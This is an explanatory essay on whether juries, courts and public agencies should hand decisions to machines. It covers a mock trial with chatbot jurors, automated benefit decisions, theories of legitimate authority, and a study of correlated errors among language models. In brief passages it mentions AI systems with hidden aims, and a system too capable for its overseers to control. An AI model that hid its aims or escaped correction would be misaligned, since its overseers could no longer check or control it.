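# Human judgement and machine decisions in juries and public institutions

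## What do juries and public bodies decide, and where do machines take part?

Juries, courts, public agencies and citizens' assemblies make decisions on behalf of a whole community. A jury decides whether the state may punish someone. A benefits agency decides who gets money to live on. Most people bound by these decisions never agreed to the arrangement. Computers now do part of the work, such as selecting benefit claims for checking and drafting arbitration awards. Whether they should do more depends on how well they do it, and on whether the judgement of a group of people has some property that a machine's output lacks, however accurate it is.

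### The trial of Henry Justus

On 24 October 2025 the law school of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill held a mock criminal trial with three chatbots as the jury: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor there, designed the exercise and presided as judge. He set it in 2036, under an imaginary AI Criminal Justice Act, and took the facts from a juvenile case he had defended while teaching in the school's legal clinic.

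The defendant, whom Kennedy named Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where one student in ten was Black. Victor Fehler, a white 15-year-old, testified that another student demanded his money while Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare. Justus testified that he never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about a robbery. The prosecution argued that Justus's size and position amounted to help, even if he never spoke or touched anyone. The case therefore depended on accomplice liability, the rule that a person who intentionally assists a crime is also guilty of it.

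Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script. Rolando Rodriguez, a data librarian at the university, set up the system that turned their speech into text and fed it to the models as the trial went on. The models then responded to one another over several rounds in front of the audience. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT first leaned towards conviction because Fehler's identification was immediate and consistent. Claude's first answer favoured acquittal because presence plus an ambiguous reaction under stress does not prove shared intent, and Grok's was "torn". After the exchange, ChatGPT's answer changed, and all three final answers were not guilty. The deliberation lasted nearly 13 minutes, according to Cade's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*. Kennedy then told the audience that a judge in the real case had convicted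 quickly and the North Carolina Court of Appeals had upheld the conviction.

Eric Muller, a law professor who watched the experiment, suspected that most of the audience left thinking trial by bot was a bad idea. Landymore reported in *Law School Tests Trial With Jury Made Up of ChatGPT, Grok* that attendees complained the chatbots could not see a witness's body language and had no human experience to draw on. The complaint about body language is weaker than it sounds, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people detect lies from a speaker's manner only slightly better than chance. Muller worried that engineers could patch each such fault, with a video feed or an invented backstory, and that enough patches would put the machines on juries.

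Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel that followed the trial, called the idea "absolutely dystopian". She wants jurors to think about how they made judgements at fifteen, and she heard nothing like that from the models. She also doubted that the models would treat nullification as an option. A jury nullifies when it acquits a defendant it believes broke the law, because it rejects the law or its use in the case. Matthew Kotzen, who chairs the university's philosophy department, thought it unsettled whether a system that predicts the next word represents the events at all. If it doesn't, it is hard to see what a reasonable doubt would be about.

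The trial could not show whether the acquittal was correct. Only the real defendant knows what he intended. His conviction doesn't settle the question, because it records what one judge concluded, and an appeal court ordinarily asks whether the evidence could support a finding of guilt, without hearing the witnesses again. The evidence also differed, since the judge heard the real witnesses, while the chatbots were given testimony from law students improvising on facts that the defendant's former lawyer had arranged. A program that printed "not guilty" for every defendant would have returned the same verdict as the chatbots.

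Even if the right verdict had been known, one trial would have shown little about the chatbots' accuracy. If one system is right nine times in ten and another tosses a coin, the first is 1.8 times as likely to reach a correct verdict (0.9 against 0.5), so one correct verdict is only slight evidence that it came from the better system. It takes eight correct verdicts in a row to push that ratio past 100. The same chatbots might also not acquit Justus a second time. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025), whose findings appear in Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case*, compared chatbot "mock jurors" with people on two cases and found that the chatbots' predictions differed from human decisions, from one another and even within a single model. Harrington and Stillwell (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini mock-trial scenarios about redacted confessions and found that the models departed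 systematically from real jurors' reasoning. But both studies measured resemblance to human jurors, and a model could differ from them because it was right more often.

### How a criminal jury works

The chatbots did only a small part of what a jury does. In English-speaking countries a criminal jury usually has twelve members. Officials draw names at random from public lists such as the electoral roll and summon more people than they need. Lawyers can then challenge individuals in the courtroom. A challenge for cause needs a reason, such as a friendship with a witness, and the judge rules on it. In most American courts each side may also strike a fixed number of people without giving a reason, though not because of their race or sex. Parliament abolished these "peremptory" challenges for England and Wales in 1988.

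The judge decides what evidence the jurors may hear and explains the law to them. The jurors decide what happened and whether it fits the offence. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt or, as English judges now put it, so that the jury is sure. Neither standard is defined as a number, but both require far more than an even chance of guilt. The chatbots' displays showed confidence scores of around 0.55 next to the word "undecided". Kotzen pointed out that this label was wrong, because a juror who is only 55 per cent sure of guilt has to acquit.

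Jurors deliberate with no judge or official in the room. In England it is generally a crime for a juror to disclose afterwards what the others said, and American courts mostly refuse to hear jurors' evidence about their deliberations when a convicted person challenges the verdict. The verdict is a word or two on each charge, without reasons. An outsider cannot tell whether the jurors disbelieved a witness, misunderstood the judge or disliked the law.

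An acquittal is also close to final. With narrow exceptions, the prosecution cannot appeal against it or try the defendant again for the same offence. Since 2005, for example, England has allowed a second trial for some serious crimes when there is new and compelling evidence. A convicted defendant can appeal.

Countries differ on how many jurors must agree. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that a conviction for a serious offence requires a unanimous jury. In England, a judge may accept a majority of eleven to one or ten to two after giving the jury at least two hours to reach unanimity. If the jurors still cannot agree, the judge discharges them and the prosecution may start again with a new jury.

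The three models in North Carolina looked more like a small bench of judges than a jury. They were not drawn by lot, they deliberated in public, and they gave reasons.

A judge sitting alone is a trained professional who usually explains the decision, so an appeal court can examine the reasons. England and Wales spent much of 2026 arguing about how many jury trials to replace with trials by judge alone. The government had planned judge-only trials in nearly all cases likely to end in prison sentences of up to three years. On 4 October 2026 it dropped most of that plan and kept judge-only trials just for lengthy and technical fraud and financial cases (Ministry of Justice, *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster*, 2026). The backlog that prompted the plan remains, with nearly 81,000 cases waiting in the Crown Court. The Bill that the House of Commons passed later in October also sends more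 cases to magistrates, who are volunteers sitting in twos and threes. Rutherford, in *Jury trials are still under threat*, objected that magistrates start after ten days of training and that over 90 per cent come from white-collar careers.

An agency official handles many similar files under rules that other people wrote, often with little discretion, and a dissatisfied applicant can usually ask for reasons and appeal. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot, commonly adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex and region. The members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, which are not binding unless a parliament or the voters adopt them. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion, but the ban stayed in place until voters changed it in a referendum the next year.

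### What kind of machine, and how much it decides

"AI" covers several quite different things in these settings. The oldest is software that applies fixed rules somebody wrote in advance, which is hardly AI. Kazakhstan's courts use such a program for orders that stop a debtor from leaving the country. According to an article on the website of Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, the program checks whether the debt exceeds a set amount and whether the debtor got proper notice. If both conditions hold, it drafts the order within a minute and a judge signs it. Given the same data, such a program returns the same answer every time, and anyone who can read the rule can work out why.

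A risk score estimates the chance that a person will, for example, miss a court date or reoffend. Statisticians fit a formula to past cases, and the formula then converts a new person's record into a score. A score of 30 per cent for reoffending means that about 30 in 100 people with similar records reoffended. The score does not distinguish between the people in that group.

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read a case file and write a decision with reasons. It generates the text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities for what might come next, so the same file can produce different wording, and sometimes a different result, on another run. The reasons read like a judge's, but they may not describe what produced the decision.

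Public bodies differ in how much they hand over to a machine, as well as in which machine they use. The machine may only advise, it may decide subject to human review (it recommends or drafts, and a person has the final say), or it may decide alone. All three arrangements were in use in late 2026.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that advises staff on which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, may contain errors or fraud. Staff then review those claims. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that a member of staff will always make the decision on the case. Staff do decide the payment, but claimants whom the model selects have to go through a review that others avoid, and the department keeps some of the selection criteria confidential. The Administrative Fairness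 Lab, a research group critical of the trial, reports that only 21 per cent of the department's reviews find a payment error. In the other 79 per cent, claimants go through a review that finds none.

The clearest case of a machine that decides subject to review comes from private justice. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration, has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. It was trained on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. According to Brodies' *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), each side submits its case in writing, the AI summarises both, the parties correct the summaries, and the AI drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award. Both parties have to opt in. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports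 that the AI itself selects its human reviewer from the association's roster.

South Africa has gone furthest in automating such decisions, with some of the simplest technology. About eight million people receive its Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month, for which they can apply only online. Software checks each applicant against government databases and deposits in the applicant's bank account, and rejects anyone whose income appears to exceed R624 a month. Humans chose the rule and the threshold, but Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) calls the process fully automated. It gives the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions for an aunt's funeral. The deposits count as income, and the applicant has no chance to explain them. In the grant's first months in 2020, allAfrica's *20 Years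 of Sassa* reports, 2.1 million applications failed because the applicant's name was in the unemployment insurance database. The agency later admitted that up to 85 per cent of those rejections may have been wrong.

The National Treasury defends the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a scheme of this size, and points to the right of appeal. But the government conceded in the High Court that an appeal could not consider new evidence, as Judge Twala (2025) recorded in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The person with the funeral money would therefore have been refused by the bank check and again on appeal. The High Court found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional in January 2025, and the government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by late November, according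 to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

In their own work, courts have mostly limited AI to an advisory role. In Illinois, Judge Sarah Smith uses an AI research tool to organise complex cases and look for weak points in rulings. Her published order reserves decisions for "independent human judgment", according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, set out the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the statement's rule that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". But Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in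 November that courts might come to accept automated rulings in low-value civil disputes, especially where both sides agree, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*.

### Legitimacy and authority

Kennedy wanted his mock trial to test four values of criminal justice: accuracy, freedom from bias, efficiency and legitimacy. He asked whether people who had spent ten years taking medical and financial advice from AI models might come to consider them equally legitimate judges of guilt. Perhaps they will, but that is a prediction about opinion. Legitimacy also has another sense, in which a change of opinion can't settle whether AI models are legitimate judges.

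Legitimacy can also mean the moral standing of a decision-making body to make and enforce decisions, whether or not people believe it has that standing. Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a body or decision as rightful, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. Either can exist without the other, as when a town respects a judge who secretly takes bribes or despises an honest one.

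Authority is the power to place others under a duty to comply, even with a decision they think mistaken. A robber can force people to hand over money, but they have no duty to do so. A court that orders a builder to pay damages, by contrast, claims that he has a duty to pay even if he is certain, and correct, that the judge misread the contract. Knowing best does not obviously give someone this power. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat and still have no authority to order him to eat it.

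Political scientists distinguish three possible sources of a public body's legitimacy, which are who takes part (input), how the process runs (throughput) and how good the results are (output). Fritz Scharpf introduced input and output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput, both in work on the European Union. A jury can appeal to all three. Its members are chosen by lot from the community that will live with the verdict, the trial follows rules of evidence and proof that protect the accused, and the verdicts, one hopes, are mostly right.

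Better software could improve the results of machine decisions, and an agency could fix much of the South African process by letting applicants explain a deposit. It is much less clear what would count as a machine taking part on the community's behalf. The American arbitration scheme avoids this problem by requiring consent, so a contractor who dislikes the AI arbitrator can choose the ordinary procedure instead. A criminal defendant cannot decline the court, and an applicant for the South African grant has no other procedure to choose.

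## Why does a verdict bind people even when it is wrong?

Suppose a jury acquits a man of murder, although the victim's brother saw him do it. The brother never agreed to let the jury decide, and he knows its verdict is wrong. Most people still think he has a duty not to hunt the man down and punish him. That duty can't depend on the verdict being correct.

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, uses the jury as a model to explain why people should obey democratic laws, including bad ones. He argues that a decision binds people because the procedure behind it tends towards right answers and is acceptable to all reasonable points of view. He calls this theory epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) gives a short version of the argument, which he develops fully in his book *Democratic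 Authority*.

### Why expertise and fairness both fall short

Unlike many democrats, Estlund grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people are better than others at finding them. But he denies that knowing better gives someone the right to rule, and he calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to treat a patient comes from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to rule must come from something else.

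Estlund also imagines that one religion is true, so its followers know things about right conduct that others don't. If knowledge gave a right to rule, everyone else would have to obey them, including people who had studied the religion honestly and concluded that it was false. Estlund thinks these people's doubt, though mistaken, prevents the followers' expertise from giving them authority.

Estlund argues that fairness without knowledge is not enough for authority, because a coin toss is fair too. If democracy mattered only because it gives everyone an equal chance to affect the result, a country could replace its elections with a random draw and save the cost of campaigns. Everyone would still have an equal chance of affecting the result, because everyone's chance would be zero. A court could likewise toss a coin for each defendant. A coin can't be bribed, but it is hard to see why the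 brother, or a prison officer, should respect the result.

People sometimes accept a random draw. In January 2018, Virginia officials settled a tied election for a seat in the state legislature by pulling a name out of a bowl. The voters had split evenly, so neither result would have been wrong, whereas a verdict in a criminal trial can be.

A jury trial makes a serious attempt to reach the correct verdict. Witnesses testify, the other side cross-examines them, and the jurors argue about what they heard. Estlund thinks this process is good enough that a prison officer who privately believes a prisoner innocent must not unlock her cell, and a victim's brother must leave an acquitted man alone even if he believes the man is guilty. If only correct verdicts were binding, every officer would have to decide for himself whether each prisoner was guilty. The duty concerns what the officer does,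 so he can still believe the jury was wrong and write to the appeal court about it. Estlund also thinks some decisions are too unjust to bind anyone, but he doesn't say exactly where that limit lies.

His examples are about third parties, and it is harder to say whether an innocent prisoner has a duty to stay in her cell. Even Thomas Hobbes, who gave the state more authority than almost any other philosopher, thought that nobody can give up the right to resist imprisonment. A verdict might therefore oblige the officer to guard an innocent prisoner without obliging her to stay.

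Estlund requires only that the procedure do clearly better than chance and that people be able to see that it does. He does not rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that large majorities are almost infallible under conditions that he doubts real voters meet.

### Who has to accept the procedure

If a procedure had to be acceptable to everyone, no government would have authority, because somebody always objects. Estlund counts only objections from "qualified" points of view. He disqualifies the crazy and the vicious, such as people who believe that their race has a right to rule the others, and leaves open who else to disqualify. A qualified view doesn't have to be true. Estlund says that even if the Pope has a direct line to God, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on grounds that only Catholics accept.

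This test is meant to treat experts and juries differently. Qualified people can reasonably disagree about who the political experts are, so no expert can claim authority on the basis of expertise. But they can all see that a trial with evidence and cross-examination is more accurate than a coin toss. Critics reply that the line between qualified and disqualified views looks arbitrary. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, takes their doubts seriously enough to look for an argument against rule by experts that doesn't depend on that distinction.

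Estlund uses an idea he calls normative consent to get from an acceptable procedure to a duty to obey. He imagines a society with no courts, in which people punish whomever they suspect. A group then designs something like the Anglo-American jury trial and asks everyone to accept its authority. Estlund thinks it would be wrong to refuse, and that anyone who does refuse therefore has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. He applies this argument to authority but not to invasions of the body. A man's refusal to give blood still counts even if it is wrong, so nobody may take his blood.

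The appeal to imaginary consent is probably the weakest part of the argument. A sceptic can say it is unnecessary, because if refusing consent is wrong when people badly need courts, that need may itself create the duty to obey a verdict. But the sceptic would still have to explain why the need for courts supports using a jury rather than a coin toss, and would presumably appeal to the jury's accuracy again.

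### A machine that convicts fewer innocent people

Suppose that juries convict 30 of every 1,000 innocent people who stand trial, and a machine convicts 10. These figures are made up, since nobody knows the true rate for juries. Suppose also that the machine convicts as many of the guilty as juries do, so it isn't just acquitting more people, guilty and innocent alike.

The argument for giving the machine the job is a version of the old argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, carried that argument over from wise people to algorithms. For a criminal court it runs as follows:

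1. Whether the defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, whatever the court decides.
2. The machine finds that answer more often than a jury does.
3. Whoever or whatever finds the correct answer more often should have the authority to decide.
4. Therefore the machine should have the authority to decide.

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) sets out the political argument in the same four steps. Many democrats deny premise 1 and treat politics as a matter of preference. Others deny premise 2 because they think political knowledge is spread evenly. Neither reply helps much in a courtroom, because the defendant either fired the gun or didn't, and the machine in this example is assumed to be more accurate. Estlund rejects premise 3, which moves from greater accuracy to authority.

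His reason was that qualified people can dispute who the experts are. A machine with a public error record might be harder to dispute, and an example of Viehoff's helps to show why. A person who can't make shoes can still tell a good shoemaker, because judging whether a shoe fits takes a different skill from making one. Two patients who disagree about medicine can both see which doctor's patients recover. But people can check a supposed moral expert's judgement only against their own, so those who disagree about morality will pick different experts.

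Whether a man fired a gun is more like a question about shoes than one about morality, because the answer can be checked. Testers could give the machine the files of a thousand old cases in which DNA or a recording has since shown what happened, and count its mistakes. They could let the machine's opponents choose the cases. Nobody can test a particular jury this way, because it hears only one trial. So a well-tested machine has a better claim to public acceptance than a philosopher-king ever had, at least on such questions.

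But the record would cover only part of what a court decides. DNA mostly settles rapes and murders in which the victim didn't know the attacker. It wouldn't have helped with Henry Justus, the defendant in the North Carolina mock trial, whose guilt depended on what he intended while he stood and stared. Many verdicts also contain a value judgement. Jurors decide whether a householder used reasonable force against a burglar or, in England, whether a defendant was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. A tester who marks the machine's answers to such questions must first decide what was reasonable, which raises Viehoff's problem with moral experts again.

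The same is true of the balance between the two kinds of mistake. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Somebody has to choose such a ratio before anyone can say which of two machines is better, and a record of their errors does not contain it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a similar gap in deciding which norms AI systems should follow. Where nobody can show which norm is correct, the hope is that a political decision by the people affected can justify the choice. Steingrüber and Baum expect neither experts nor votes to be enough alone. A parliament could set the ratio and leave the machine to apply it, which would keep much of the moral judgement with elected people.

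Another objection comes from Estlund's reply to John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund's "demographic objection" is that educated people might share some other trait, such as indifference to the poor, that cancels the benefit of their education. According to Mulligan's *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Estlund doesn't require the objector to give evidence of such a trait or even say what it is, and it may be impossible to test for. A critic of the machine could similarly argue that its good average hides some fault that nobody has found.

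Mulligan thinks this makes objecting far too easy, because no evidence could answer such a suspicion and it would apply equally to every other form of rule. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection fails if it would also rule out every plausible alternative, including democracy. Voters have biases too, and researchers have documented some of them. Estlund tries to protect equal voting by treating it as the default. He argues that unequal voting needs extra justification because it places some people formally and permanently under others. Mulligan answers that if coercion is what needs justifying, the default should be no government.

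Mulligan seems to have the stronger argument where courts are concerned. Juries deliberate in secret and give no reasons, so a hidden fault is at least as easy to imagine in a jury as in a machine that has been tested on a thousand cases. If bare suspicion is enough to disqualify the machine, it also disqualifies the jury. If objectors must instead provide evidence, the machine's makers can try to answer it. A critic who shows that the machine's ten wrongful convictions fall mainly on one ethnic group has a serious objection that anybody can check.

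Estlund's theory could therefore support the machine. He says that democracy has authority because it is the most accurate procedure *among those generally acceptable*. If all qualified people came to accept a machine court for some class of cases, the same reasoning would favour the machine there. Normative consent also supports the jury less than it seemed to. In the society without courts, refusing the jury was wrong because the alternative was private vengeance, but refusing a jury may not be wrong when a more accurate court is available.

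None of this would cancel existing jury verdicts. Suppose the machine reviews old files and reports that a woman convicted by a jury is almost certainly innocent. On Estlund's account, her guard still has no right to release her, because the jury trial was decent and the machine holds no office. But an appeal court would have a strong reason to hear her case quickly.

### The case for the more accurate procedure

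Of every 1,000 innocent people tried in the invented example, juries send 20 more to prison than the machine would. It would be hard to explain to one of the 20 that she is in prison because some reasonable people might not have accepted a better court. People who hold an instrumental view of authority think no such explanation would be adequate, because they regard courts and parliaments as tools and think we should use whichever tool works better.

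In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that humanity should eventually give AI systems most high-stakes decisions, because they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. There should first be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and they should prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company, before they get larger ones. Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that this takes power from people partly by arguing that, on several plausible views, a way of making decisions should be judged by the quality of the decisions, whether or not people had a say.

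Better verdicts may be a good reason to set up a machine court, but they don't by themselves show that anyone has a duty to obey it. A candidate who loses an election can't start issuing orders just because she would have governed better. Someone first has to put the better procedure in charge, and the instrumental view does little to settle who may do that.

The American philosopher Jason Brennan, who favours epistocracy, tries to avoid the expert/boss fallacy. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes his reply in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan claims that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that experts have a right to rule. One of his main examples is a jury. If jurors convict a man after sleeping through the evidence, they wrong him, and it is hard to believe that their verdict has any authority. But his principle only rules out incompetent decision-makers,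 so it doesn't count against a competent jury merely because a machine is more accurate.

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, partly agrees with Brennan. He compares epistocracy with paternalism, which he defines as interfering with people's choices to prevent their mistakes. Adults have a right against it and young children mostly don't, because children's judgement is poor and their parents' is much better. Estlund asks whether a large enough gap in competence could justify epistocracy in the same way. He believes democrats can and must answer this challenge. He thinks the gap alone is probably not enough, because a more competent person is not entitled to take over from someone who is already competent. Applied to courts, this suggests that juries need a minimum level of competence. A jury that convicts 30 in 1,000 innocent defendants plausibly meets it and one that convicts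 300 surely does not, but Estlund doesn't say where the minimum lies.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered another way to base authority on accuracy. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by following their own judgement. Viehoff, who defends a variant of the idea, gives the example of a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't treat him but can tell another passenger what to do. She already has a duty to help save the man, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do it, so she should do what the doctor says because he says it.

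A prison officer is in a similar position. He already has reason to hold the guilty and release the innocent, and he will do this better by following an accurate court than by trusting his own hunches. He will do it better still by following the machine, and he doesn't have to understand how it works. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's account requires people to be able to assess an authority's track record, but not to follow its reasoning. Of the theories of authority considered so far, this one is the most favourable to machines.

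Viehoff adds two conditions, however. People must be able to identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the original question, or following the expert gains them nothing. And for the expert to have political authority, most of them must identify the same expert. Suppose three companies sell judging machines, each with an impressive record on its own test cases, and the machines give conflicting answers about a defendant. The police trust one machine, the prison trusts another and the victim's family trusts the third. Each follows a source that is better than its own judgement, but there is still no verdict. A public test could reduce this problem for questions of fact, but only if people agree on which test to trust.

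Lippert-Rasmussen criticises Estlund on different grounds. He thinks the appeal to qualified disagreement does not rule out some kinds of epistocracy, and that Estlund considers too few of them. But he also rejects premise 3, on the separate ground that the choice of who decides can change the available options. Suppose a town is short of water. Residents will ration it voluntarily if their elected council asks, but will ignore the same request from a board of engineers. The board therefore has to choose among measures that the police can enforce. Even if it picks the best of those, the council may do better with its second-best voluntary scheme. A machine court could have the same problem if witnesses were less willing to come forward for it. Whether they would be is an empirical question that a test on old case files could not answer.

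### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, defends democracy on grounds that depend less on whether its decisions are good. People disagree about what justice requires, and everyone's view leans towards the interests and experiences they know best. If one group's judgement settles the matter for everybody, the rest can reasonably conclude that their interests count for less. Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise, and that giving everyone an equal say does this.

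A jury fits the idea fairly well. Anyone can understand a draw by lot, and a bus driver who sits on a jury has the same vote as a professor. A machine court gives nobody a vote on the verdict, but its operators could publish how often it wrongly convicts people of each race and income. That might make unequal treatment far easier to see than it is in a jury room. Christiano would probably answer that such figures show people how the court treats them but give them no part in deciding.

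Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by experts don't apply to rule by an AI system. The objection about equality does look weaker against AI, because extra votes for graduates would raise one class of citizens above another, while a machine judge belongs to no class (though the company that trains it may have interests of its own). Donahue instead objects that a people, as distinct from its individual members, needs the chance to build up a record of moral achievement. If a machine makes the hard decisions, the community can't take credit for them. This is a reason to value juries, but it is a weak justification to offer the 20 extra people in prison.

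Most citizens never sit on a jury, and their equal say in criminal justice comes mainly from electing the people who make the law. Those lawmakers could create a machine court, just as they create courts with professional judges whom nobody elects. Viehoff notes that an expert's knowledge may give her no authority by itself, yet still be a good reason to appoint her to an office that already has authority on other grounds. Only the people who appoint her need to be able to tell that she is an expert, not the people under her. Similarly, a machine's verdicts could bind people because an elected parliament gave it the job, with its accuracy as the parliament's reason for choosing it.

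Viehoff warns that if the office's authority comes from the equality of the procedures behind it, preserving that equality may have to come before improving accuracy further. A parliament would have to remain able to read the machine's record, change its target ratio of errors and dismiss it. That is feasible for a system that decides who fired a gun, because people can check a sample of its answers. Rost doubts it would be feasible for a system far more capable than any human institution, because such a system would understand its overseers much better than they understood it.

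## Do twelve people bring something that several AI models do not?

A jury's verdict combines the judgement of twelve people. If they make different mistakes, the group can be right more often than any one member. A court could try to get the same benefit by asking several AI models instead of one, as the North Carolina mock trial did. How much either group gains depends on how often its members make the same mistake.

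### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the possible gain in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is

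P = Σ C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m), added up for every m from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of n. Suppose each voter is right 70 per cent of the time. Three voters are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two of them are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With nine voters the figure rises to 90.1 per cent. Large numbers can make up for very weak voters. If each is right only 51 per cent of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right about 74 per cent of the time and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent.

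If voters are right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes a large majority almost certainly wrong. Goodin and Estlund point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that a 60–40 vote could therefore mean the average voter is right 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent, and we can't tell which from the count.

Jurors who are usually right can also be badly wrong about innocent defendants. Imagine that 80 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that a lazy juror ignores the evidence and votes to convict nine defendants in ten. He is right in 74 per cent of cases. But nine jurors like him, voting by majority, would convict an innocent person 99.9 per cent of the time. To apply the theorem to courts, we have to assume that jurors do better than chance with innocent defendants as well as with guilty ones.

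Criminal juries also need far more than a bare majority. If twelve independent jurors were each right 70 per cent of the time, they would all vote for the correct verdict in only 1.4 per cent of trials, and almost all the remaining trials would end without a verdict. Most real juries reach a verdict, so either jurors see the case in much the same way from the start or some change their minds in the jury room.

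### How much shared errors cost

If two voters always make the same mistakes, the second vote adds nothing. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when voters always err together. A group of k voters with average error correlation ρ has an effective number of votes equal to

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as large, so the group is as noisy as a smaller number of independent voters. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent voters. Adding more voters of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed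 1/ρ, which here is about 2.6.

That correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The task in two of them, MNLI and SNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task in the third, AlphaNLI, is to choose which of two explanations better fits a short story. To find out what independent voting would have achieved, Kohli simulated panels in which each model kept its own error rates on easy, medium and hard questions but made its errors independently of the others.

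| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine models, per cent right | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Best single model, per cent right | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Simulated independent voting, per cent right | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Shortfall, percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten human answers | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

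All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The best single model matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two sets. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because Kohli needed the answers to know which model was best, and the best model was not the same across the three sets.

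Using models from different companies did little to help. Errors were more correlated between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), at 0.60, than between two OpenAI models, at 0.44. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes and lowered its accuracy. Giving more weight to the better models closed at most 11 per cent of the gap.

The bottom row of the table is weak evidence that people are about twice as independent as models. Kohli drew ten answers at a time from the 100 people's answers that came with each question, rather than assembling human panels. This hides any tendency of similar people to err on the same questions. Nine people would also score a little lower than ten, at about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 by the same formula.

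A more serious problem is that the majority of those same 100 people defined the right answer. If 80 of them shared a misconception, Kohli's scoring would count it as correct. It would mark the other 20 people wrong, along with any models that avoided the misconception, so those models would appear to share an error. The method therefore tends to make people look more independent than they are, and it can make models look less independent than they are.

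The models' shared errors don't depend on this scoring. Kohli also tested the nine models on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers with its own answer key, and they were worth 1.99 independent votes there.

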